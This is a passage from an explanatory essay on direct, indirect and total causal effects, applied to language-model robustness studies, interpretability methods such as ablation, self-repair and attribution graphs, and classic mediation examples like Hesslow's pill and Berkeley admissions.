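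Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and later added LLaMA and Alpaca. The results are dated, but they show what comparing total and direct effects can reveal. When they measured changes in the probability of the correct answer, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, had a total effect about 1,000 times its direct effect. Yet its top answer changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The total effect alone would have made the model look responsive to the arithmetic. The GPT-3 version Davinci-003 did much better. Its direct effect was 0.17, and the difference between the two effects was 84%. On problems with three numbers, its direct effect rose to 0.87, so it usually changed its answer even though the correct result stayed the same.

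From this, Stolfo and colleagues inferred that larger models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) were more sensitive to the correct result but not necessarily more robust, and that the GPT-3 Davinci models improved on both. They could not tell whether size or training caused the improvement. Size alone does not determine the gap, since LLaMA with 7 billion parameters had a larger one than GPT-NeoX with 20 billion (9.0% against 5.2%).

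They treated the wording of the problems similarly, comparing templates that need the same operation with templates that need a different one. Their graph has no mediator between the irrelevant part of the wording and the answer, so what they call the direct effect of the wording is also its total effect.

### Meaning and wording

Han and colleagues, whose total direct effect of a question's meaning came up in the first section, paired it with the natural indirect effect of the wording. They started from questions that a model had answered correctly, and recorded how often two kinds of edit changed its answer:

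- Edits that change both the meaning and the wording give the total effect.
- Edits that change only the wording give the approximate indirect effect.

The approximate direct effect of meaning is the difference between the effects of two kinds of edit. In the problem "What is 50 times 20?", the first kind hides the number 50, and the second hides a neighbouring word such as "is".

For tasks without such keywords, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the questions and then checked whether the correct answer had changed. This check doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same. One question is whether "Sarah has a dog" follows from "Sarah has a pet". In the version meant to change only the wording, Sarah has a dog and the question is whether she has a car. The correct answer is still no, but the meaning is different. So for these tasks, Han and colleagues held the correct answer fixed, as Stolfo and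 colleagues did for the arithmetic problems, but they didn't hold the meaning fixed.

They tested 12 models on five tasks. For most models, the direct effect of meaning was positive and rose with accuracy. By comparing the two effects, they inferred that closed models, from the GPT and Claude families, relied more on meaning, while open models such as Llama were more sensitive to wording, though this sensitivity fell with model size. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding can't be carried over to current ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters had a negative direct effect on the task with Sarah's pets, but that task had only 70 questions.

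The comparison may also give less information than two separate measurements. A multiplication problem with a hidden number has no answer, so almost any model that reads the numbers will change its output. If nearly all answers change, the total effect is close to 1 and the direct effect is about 1 minus the indirect effect. A model that changes its answer in 20% of cases when only the wording changes would then get about 0.8 for meaning and 0.2 for wording. Both numbers would come from the same observation, that the model is fairly robust to hidden words, so the 0.8 would give no further evidence about whether it understands multiplication.

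## Direct and total effects of components inside a neural network

To find out which parts of a language model produce an answer, researchers overwrite its internal activations, whereas the studies of texts changed the input text and compared the model's answers. In these experiments, the feature is a component, such as a layer or a single neuron, and its mediators are the later components that use its output.

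### Two measurements of one component

A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a long vector. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, a block of neurons, processes each token separately. The running sum at a token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model divides this sum by a scale factor $\sigma$, which depends on the vector's length, and computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit. If $c_j$ is the output of component $j$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector for token $i$, then, leaving out constants,

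$$\text{logit}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_j c_j \cdot w_i.$$

We can measure a component's importance by its term in this sum, $c_j \cdot w_i / \sigma$, which many researchers call direct logit attribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is a direct effect. If we set the component's output to zero and kept $\sigma$ and all other outputs fixed, the logit would fall by exactly this amount.

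The other way to measure a component's effect is ablation, which replaces the component's output and runs the rest of the network again. The later layers receive a different residual stream and compute different outputs, so ablation measures a total effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing its contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2. The direct effect of the ablation is $-0.5$ and the total effect is $-0.2$, so the later components must have added 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this difference self-repair.

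Subtracting a direct effect from a total effect is unreliable when the feature and the mediator interact (see the first section). Here the subtraction is safe as long as $\sigma$ stays the same, because the outputs add up in the formula for the logit. The 0.3 is then the indirect effect of the ablation. If $\sigma$ changes, it rescales every term, and the difference also contains an interaction.

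### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation requires a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many texts, and resample ablation uses the component's value on another text. These are different interventions, so they have different total effects.

In a made-up example, a neuron's activation is 6 on the statement we are studying, 5 on average, and 2 on a similar statement with the opposite answer. Each unit of activation directly adds 1 to the correct answer's logit, and the later layers then subtract half of that.

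| Ablation | New activation | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Resample, opposite statement | 2 | −4 | −2 |

The neuron looks six times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. If its activation never falls below 1 on real texts, zero ablation also puts the network in a state that no text could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that networks may respond erratically to such states.

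The effect measured by resample ablation depends on which text the replacement value comes from. A value from an unrelated text removes nearly everything the component contributed, while one from a closely matched text removes only what differs between the two texts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. A neuron that responds equally to any city would have no effect in this comparison, even if the model needs it to answer.

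### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) describe *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* as a first attempt to interpret language-processing models with mediation analysis. They gave versions of GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change in the ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

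In this design, the feature is a word in the prompt and the component is the mediator. To measure the direct effect, researchers change "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but hold a neuron at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man".

The second procedure is also a resample ablation of the neuron, so its result is both an indirect effect of the word and a total effect of the neuron. "Direct effect" also has two meanings. Vig and colleagues use it for the part of the word's influence that bypasses the neuron, whereas direct logit attribution measures the part of the neuron's influence that bypasses later components.

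The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The attention head experiments used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an indirect effect as changing all of them. The effects of single heads nearly summed to their joint effect, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3% across model sizes. For all heads together, the direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect, so there was little interaction.

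For neurons, by contrast, the individual indirect effects in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, but changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other's effects.

Part of this amplification may come from measuring relative changes in a ratio. Suppose each of ten neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.6, whatever the others do. Each has an effect of 0.6, so the individual effects sum to 6, but together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 110, for an effect of 109. On a logarithmic scale, the individual effects would sum exactly to the joint effect. Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to other metrics, but researchers who claim synergy still need to state the scale they used.

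### The Hydra effect

Ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later components that rely on it, so one might expect ablation to do at least as much damage as direct logit attribution predicts. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain person plays. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

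For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the same token than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and lower it less when an earlier layer no longer promotes that token.

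At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little to compensate for.

A small model shows why we can't tell the two mechanisms apart using only the two measurements. Suppose the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component we ablate and $f$ is a later component. Before the ablation, $x = 1$.

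| | $f$ when $x = 1$ | $f$ when $x = 0$ | Output before and after | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the later component cancels $x$ and stops when $x$ is removed. In the second, it does nothing until $x$ is removed, then replaces it. The direct and total effects are the same in both rows, so telling the two cases apart also requires checking what the later component did before the ablation.

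The backup case resembles the OR classifier, in which gray hair made no difference once wrinkles were present. $x$ can have a total effect of 0 and still play a part in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues therefore caution against calling a component unimportant just because ablating it does little damage. But someone who wants to know whether removing the component would change the model's answers needs the total effect.

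### Where the compensation comes from

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, in several families of models and on general text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablating them. Ablation sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

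They found compensation even for heads in the last layer of a model with no later head or neuron to respond. The explanation is the scale factor. If $S$ is its value before the ablation and $S'$ its value afterwards, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. Removing the head's output makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number.

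Among the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect, the ratio exceeded 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values. Since rescaling follows from simple arithmetic, it isn't evidence that training taught the model to repair itself.

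They also traced some of the compensation to individual neurons that counteract the head in the intact model, as in the erasure row above. In Llama-7B, one neuron could compensate for 10% of a certain head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons that compensated varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

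The best-studied case is GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task from the section on abstraction, where the model has to supply the right name. Researchers knew that when they ablated the heads that normally copy this name, other heads partly compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. After the ablation, the model's prediction of the name is weaker, so these two heads suppress it less.

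Other heads, called backup heads, do little in the intact model and help only when the main ones are gone, so ablating one head at a time tends to miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads on how well they place eight known backup heads above the others, where random order would score 0.5 and perfect order 1. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scores 0.60, while ranking them by how much their importance grows after the main heads are ablated scores 0.94.

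*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) confirms that several mechanisms contribute to the compensation, dividing it into weaker suppression of the predicted token, changes in other heads and MLP layers, and rescaling. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the total compensation was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLP layers. Compensation also occurred when the heads' weights were stored with only 4 bits per weight, which damages the heads but leaves them active, so zero ablation can't be the only cause.

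Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is too noisy to have one explanation. They argue that later components always respond in proportion to the earlier component, usually counteracting it, rather than switching on when something is missing. In their account, ablation removes part of what the later components were counteracting.

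To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed a component by degrees. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ in one attribute, and placed every possible replacement value on a scale. The value for the current statement is 1, the value for its partner is $-1$, and the midpoint is 0. For the invented neuron above, with activations 6 and 2, mean ablation lies at 0.5 and zero ablation at $-2$, beyond the opposite statement. They call the position on this scale the dose, $\lambda$, and predict that a later component's contribution to the answer is

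$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the later component opposes the earlier one. If a backup switched on only below some dose, the line would have a bend.

In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the true-or-false answer. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 responded reliably to changes in these neurons, and 52 of those 68 opposed the changes. Straight lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and $-1$ predicted most of the variation at the half doses between them, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of ten attention heads fitted the same pattern, and all seven opposed the changes.

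This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair was already present as opposition, but it is not conclusive for general text, where Rushing and Nanda found most of the noise. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 need not hold elsewhere. The response also flattens beyond dose $-1$, and zero ablation can fall in that range. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies measured different components on different texts.

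### Components that gradients miss

Ablating every component of a large model takes too long. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each ablation requires a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the total effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. It multiplies this gradient by the difference between the activation's values on the two prompts:

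$$\hat I(n) = \big(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

Here $L$ is the measure of the model's output. Kramár and colleagues found two reasons this estimate can miss important components. One is saturation. If a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, although a large change would have a noticeable one.

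The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of $-9$, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, and the neuron looks a tenth as important as it is. The compensation described above makes this kind of near-cancellation more likely.

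Their remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. This is the same as holding that layer's output at its original value, so each estimate is a direct effect with that layer as the fixed mediator. If the $-9$ passes through layer 20, the estimate with layer 20 blocked is 10. They average the absolute values of these estimates over all layers, so they no longer miss a neuron because one layer cancels its effect.

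In Pythia-12B, with the pair of prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, they examined the most serious misses that this remedy corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. In the third, the direct effect was 0, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths. The remedy helps less when effects are averaged over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation depends on the pair.

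The resulting score is not a total effect, and it can be high for a neuron whose true total effect is near zero. Kramár and colleagues use it only to list candidates, which they then check by ablation.

Kramár and colleagues point out that ranking components by their direct effects, though it takes little compute, would miss every component that affects the output only through other components. Components at earlier tokens, for example, have no direct effect on the next word, because attention heads must first carry their information to the last token.

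### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show the direct effects between learned features, rather than between the network's built-in components, for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and together approximate the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at any token.

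Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back as constants and fix the attention patterns and scale factors at the values they had on that prompt. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

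In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, through features that promote each word's first letter.

Suppose a graph has two features, A and B, with these weights:

- A → B: 0.5
- B → output: 0.8
- A → output: 0.3

The direct effect of A on the output is 0.3 per unit, and its total effect in the graph is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$. If another replacement model has no feature B and A's own output carries B's influence instead, A's direct effect becomes 0.7. The total effect stays the same, as it did when we left gray hair out of the face model.

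With many features, one can sum over all paths by putting the weights into a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from node $i$ to node $j$. The powers $W^2$, $W^3$ and so on contain the sums over paths with two edges, three edges and so on. All edges point forward, so these powers eventually become zero, and the total effects are

$$T = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I.$$

For the order A, B, output, this gives

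$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.7 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues label each edge of a published graph with its weight multiplied by the activation of the feature it comes from. If A has activation 4 and is B's only input, B has activation 2. The edges are then 2 from A to B, 1.6 from B to the output and 1.2 from A to the output. The total effect of A is $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$, but multiplying the edges on the path through B gives $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$ for that path alone. Dividing each edge into B by B's activation before multiplying corrects this.

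Graphs for real prompts can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

The meaning of such an influence score depends on whether it keeps the signs of the edges. If the direct weight from A to the output were $-0.3$, A's total effect would be $-0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1$, but adding absolute values along the paths would still give 0.7. If one also rescaled the inputs of each node to sum to 1, A would score 1, since everything in this graph starts from A. Absolute values are useful for pruning because they keep two strong paths that cancel, but the result is not a total effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a second-hand account of the procedure, describes influence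 as signed and ranks features by its absolute size. Before reporting influence as a causal effect, it helps to check at which step the software takes the absolute value.

Even a correct signed sum over all paths is a total effect only within the local replacement model. That model holds the attention patterns, the scale factors and the errors fixed. These are all mediators in the original network, so the sum is a direct effect with respect to that network. In the acronym example, the word "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which words the model attends to.

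Features also have thresholds. Suppose that B in the example receives 2 from A and 1 from another feature, and is active only if its total input exceeds 1.5. The graph predicts that removing A lowers B from 3 to 1, but B would fall to 0 because its remaining input is below the threshold. To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. They found that the two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

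Anthropic released tools for making these graphs in May 2025, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, replicated and extended the work. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) computes the edges in the same way, with the nonlinear parts frozen. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also takes images as input. It uses per-layer transcoders, each of which approximates one MLP.

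The choice of transcoder affects which mediators exist. If several layers strengthen the same concept in turn, a graph from per-layer transcoders may need a feature for each layer, with edges from one to the next, like the chain of copies between season and temperature in the bicycle example. A single cross-layer feature can write to all those layers, so the same influence appears as one direct edge.

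A direct effect can still pass through components that the causal graph leaves out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a direct effect between two features can pass through an attention head, because heads are not nodes in its graph. A researcher who used heads as nodes would call the same effect indirect.

An analyst can also build the graph from the network's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this and measures how much of the influence from prompt to output passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. When the graph includes all neurons, no influence passes through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders did better than neurons on this measure, but another did not. Using neurons avoids the need for a learned replacement for the MLPs, but neurons often mix several concepts.

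### Does the network supply its own mediators?

In the face example, someone had to decide whether age affects gray hair. Inside a neural network, nobody has to guess which variables affect which. McGrath and colleagues note that we know the network's causal model down to the individual parameters, can read every variable and can intervene as often as we like. One could argue that direct effects have a fixed meaning here because the program determines the causal graph.

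Direct logit attribution supports this argument to some extent. A layer's direct effect on a logit is the sum of the direct effects of its heads or neurons, because their outputs add up. Unlike the direct effects of age, an earlier head's direct effect also stays the same when we describe later layers in more detail, as long as we hold all of their outputs fixed.

But the program also stores the residual stream after each layer, and every component affects the output through this running sum. If we count the stored sums as variables and hold them fixed, all components before the last layer have a direct effect of zero. To get a useful number, McGrath and colleagues treat the final residual stream as one sum of all the layers' outputs. This choice is sensible, but it isn't the only one consistent with the program.

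The larger difficulty is choosing the units, since knowing every parameter doesn't tell us which ones to use. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers but acknowledged that layers are probably too coarse. Kramár and colleagues studied neurons and parts of attention heads, and they note growing evidence that single neurons do not correspond to meaningful concepts. Learned features are often easier to name, but as the section on abstraction showed, a different dictionary can change what a feature with a given name stands for.

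Total effects avoid only part of this problem. If we replace a head's output with a given value and run the real network, the change in the answer is the same however we describe the later layers. But a head's total effect still depends on the replacement value, and the total effects of individual heads don't sum to their combined effect. For example, if two heads in a layer can each supply the right name, ablating them one at a time may make both look unimportant, even though ablating the whole layer would make it look essential.

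## Questions that only a direct or path-specific effect answers

A feature can have a total effect of zero even when no backup could replace it, because it may push the output up along one path and down by the same amount along another. Anyone who looks only at total effects will then miss both influences. Sometimes this doesn't matter, but the total effect doesn't answer some questions, including the one a court asks about discrimination, even when it isn't zero.

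### A pill that causes and prevents thrombosis

The standard example of cancellation comes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow. A birth-control pill produces a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 10,000 women get thrombosis in a year if they neither take the pill nor become pregnant. The pill adds 4 cases per 10,000 women who take it, and pregnancy adds 10 per 10,000 who become pregnant. Half the women become pregnant without the pill and a tenth with it. The rate per 10,000 is then $2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$ without the pill and $2 + 4 + 0.1 \times 10 = 7$ with it. The total effect is 0, the direct effect is $+4$ and the indirect effect through pregnancy is $-4$.

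A health authority that wants to know whether prescribing the pill to these women would change the number of thromboses needs only the zero. A manufacturer deciding whether to remove the chemical needs to know about the paths, since a pill without it would lower the rate from 7 to 3. So does a doctor whose patients differ from this population:

| Women | Pregnant without and with the pill | Thrombosis without and with the pill | Total effect | Direct effect |
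|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot become pregnant | 0% and 0% | 2 and 6 | +4 | +4 |
| Population above | 50% and 10% | 7 and 7 | 0 | +4 |
| More likely to conceive | 80% and 10% | 10 and 7 | −3 | +4 |

Pearl uses Hesslow's example to argue that the direct effect can be more useful than the total effect in science and policy. The direct effect represents a stable biological relationship, while the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that influences pregnancy.

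This is true of the table only because the pill and pregnancy don't interact in it. If the chemical caused clots only in women who weren't pregnant, the natural direct effect would be 4, 2 and 0.8 in the three groups, because it holds pregnancy at its rate without the pill. The controlled direct effects would still be the same in every group, 4 for women who aren't pregnant and 0 for women who are. So only the controlled effects can safely be carried over to another population, provided the biology is the same there.

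### Net and component effects

Hitchcock (2001) argued in *A Tale of Two Effects* that asking whether the pill causes or prevents thrombosis conflates two concepts, the net effect and the component effects along each route. The terms come from mechanics, where component forces combine into a net force.

Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, gives a use for both net and component effects. Carla could easily become pregnant but refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. Her reasoning is wrong because pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill's net effect among women like her is to lower the risk. But if people ask a manufacturer for a safer pill, it can't reply that its pill already prevents thrombosis, because they want it to remove the component effect that doesn't go through pregnancy.

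The philosopher Ellery Eells denied that the pill affects thrombosis in two ways within any one population. According to Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*, Eells granted that the pill would have a different total effect on women whose chance of pregnancy it didn't change, but he thought this irrelevant to women in whom it acts along both paths. He and Elliott Sober also gave a good example against holding mediators fixed. If you call someone and they pick up the phone, your call clearly mattered, yet it makes no difference once we hold the ringing fixed.

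Weinberger replies to Eells that a direct effect need not refer to a different group of women. We take the same women, with the same equations, and give pregnancy the value it would have had without the pill. He also criticizes Hitchcock for not explaining how net and component effects are related. In some models Hitchcock's component effect is a controlled direct effect, but Hitchcock does not say at what value to hold the mediator.

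Weinberger prefers to read a path-specific effect as the answer to a "what if" question about how the output would respond if only that path transmitted the change. On this reading, path-specific effects don't have to add up to the total effect.

### Gender and admission at Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, break down the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

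| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four departments and at a slightly lower rate in two. Their overall admission rate was lower because 93% of them applied to departments C to F, which rejected most applicants of either sex, while about half of the men applied to A and B.

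Let us treat the difference between the groups as an effect of gender. The total effect of being a woman instead of a man is then $-14.2$ percentage points. If the causal graph contains only gender and admission, all of this counts as direct. If we name department as a mediator, the formulas from the first section give very different results:

| Change from man to woman | Percentage points |
|---|---|
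| Total effect | −14.2 |
| Direct effect, departments as the men chose them | +7.0 |
| Direct effect, departments as the women chose them | 0.0 |
| Indirect effect, at the men's admission rates | −14.2 |

The first direct effect is the natural direct effect, and almost nine tenths of it comes from department A, where women had a large advantage and many men applied. The second is the total direct effect, which gives department A little weight because few women applied there. The admission rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the 0.0 could be off by up to one percentage point. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

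Holding one mediator, department choice, fixed removes women's apparent disadvantage, and by one measure reverses it. But all these estimates of the direct effect rely on the assumption that the men and women who applied to the same department were equally strong candidates. If the women who applied to department A were better prepared than the men, their 82% admission rate doesn't show that the department favoured them.

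Such differences can arise from the comparison itself. In Weinberger's example, the flow of water into a bathtub and the size of its drain may be unrelated, but once we know the depth of the water, a larger drain implies a stronger flow. Similarly, if gender and preparation both influence where people apply, they can be correlated within a department even if they are unrelated among applicants as a whole. An auditor who can rerun an admissions program on the same application with another gender entered avoids this problem.

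### What a court asks

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a United States appeals court said that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". Pearl reads this as a question about the natural direct effect. The parties are not disputing whether gender affects qualifications or whether qualifications affect hiring.

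The total effect can mislead such a court in both directions. At Berkeley, a court that relied on it would blame a department for women's decisions to apply elsewhere. In another case, the total effect could be zero because an employer's preference for men offset the better qualifications of the women who applied.

The court also has to choose whose application to start from. If the departments had treated men's applications as women's, the men's chances would have risen by 7.0 points on average. A woman who sues is asking instead whether she would have had better chances as a man applying to the same department. On average, women's chances would not have been better. For such complaints, Peña likewise takes "woman" as the reference value, from which the change starts. Weinberger makes the same distinction for the pill. The direct effect relevant to a woman who takes it differs from the one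 relevant to a woman who doesn't.

Someone may still be responsible for the $-14.2$. People might complain that the university gave too few places to the departments where women applied, or that it steered women towards those departments. Both complaints are about the effect that passes through department, which holding department fixed would remove.

### Predicting the result of a blind procedure

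Pearl proposes using the natural indirect effect to predict what difference between men and women would remain if the people who decide couldn't see an applicant's gender. For Berkeley that effect is $-14.2$ points, so hiding gender would not have narrowed the gap.

Peña agrees that the policy switches off the direct path, but does not agree that the natural indirect effect does. In the formula for that effect, the departments still respond to gender, and we have only told them that everyone is a man. If we instead tell them that everyone is a woman, the predicted gap between women and men becomes $-21.2$ points.

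His alternative gives every applicant to a department an average of the men's and women's admission rates, weighted by the shares of men and women in the whole pool:

$$IE = \sum_m \big(P(m \mid x') - P(m \mid x)\big) \sum_{g} E(Y \mid g, m)\,P(g).$$

Here $m$ runs over departments and $g$ over the two genders. To derive the formula, Peña assumes that the direct path runs through some unmeasured variable, such as the hirer's predisposition towards the applicant, and then reverses the arrow from gender to this variable. The new graph fits the same data. In it, gender influences the outcome only through the named mediator, so gender's total effect in the new graph can serve as the indirect effect in the original. The matching direct effect weights each department by its share of all applicants, as Freedman and colleagues did.

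For Berkeley, Peña's measures give an indirect effect of $-17.0$ and a direct effect of $+4.2$. These sum to $-12.8$ rather than the total effect of $-14.2$, because his measures don't add up to the total either when there is interaction.

Peña presents such measures as the correct answer to this kind of policy question, but whether they are correct depends on what the departments do once they can't see gender. Suppose each department keeps its number of places and admits men and women at its present overall rate. Department A would then admit 64% of its applicants, because 88% of them are men, whereas Peña's formula uses 70%. The predicted gap would be $-15.5$ points, which matches neither his figure nor Pearl's. Peña's measures don't need a reference value, but they still rely on an assumption about how the decision-makers would behave.

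### Which paths are permissible

A court or auditor may accept some mediators and object to others, and the objection may concern only part of what a mediator carries. A hiring model that uses qualifications shows the problem. In this invented example, $X$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $W$ is years of work experience and $S$ is the applicant's previous salary:

$$W = 10 - 2X + U_W, \qquad S = 2W - 3X + U_S, \qquad \text{score} = 2W + S.$$

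The typical man has 10 years of experience, a salary of 20 and a score of 40. The typical woman has 8 years, a salary of 13 and a score of 29. The total effect of gender on the score is therefore $-11$. The model has no gender column, so an auditor who studied only its inputs would find nothing about gender, and the direct effect with experience and salary held fixed is 0.

Suppose the auditor accepts that experience is a qualification and that salaries rise with it. Women in this example also earn 3 less than men with the same experience, and the auditor objects to a model that reproduces this difference. Neither 0 nor $-11$ measures the effect the auditor objects to.

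Pearl defines a path-specific effect by choosing a set of arrows in the graph. When the feature changes, the chosen arrows carry the new values of their sources, and all other arrows carry the values their sources had before. The path-specific effect is the effect of the change in this modified model.

| Paths the auditor objects to | Experience used in the score | Salary used in the score | Effect |
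|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → score | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Gender → salary → score | 10 | 17 | −3 |
| Every path through salary | 10 | 13 | −7 |
| Every path | 8 | 13 | −11 |

The second row describes a man whose previous employer paid him as it would have paid a woman with his experience. The third row suits an auditor who thinks a hiring model shouldn't use previous salary at all. In that row, the salary equation uses 8 years of experience while the score uses 10.

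We can run the hiring model on any of these combinations once we know the input values. The third row requires the experience that the same person would have had as a man and as a woman, but a personnel file records only one of these. The linear equations supply the other by assuming that the difference is two years for everyone. Without such an assumption, data may not determine the effect. Pearl notes that this can happen even when all noise terms are independent, although data do determine the natural direct and indirect effects under that condition.

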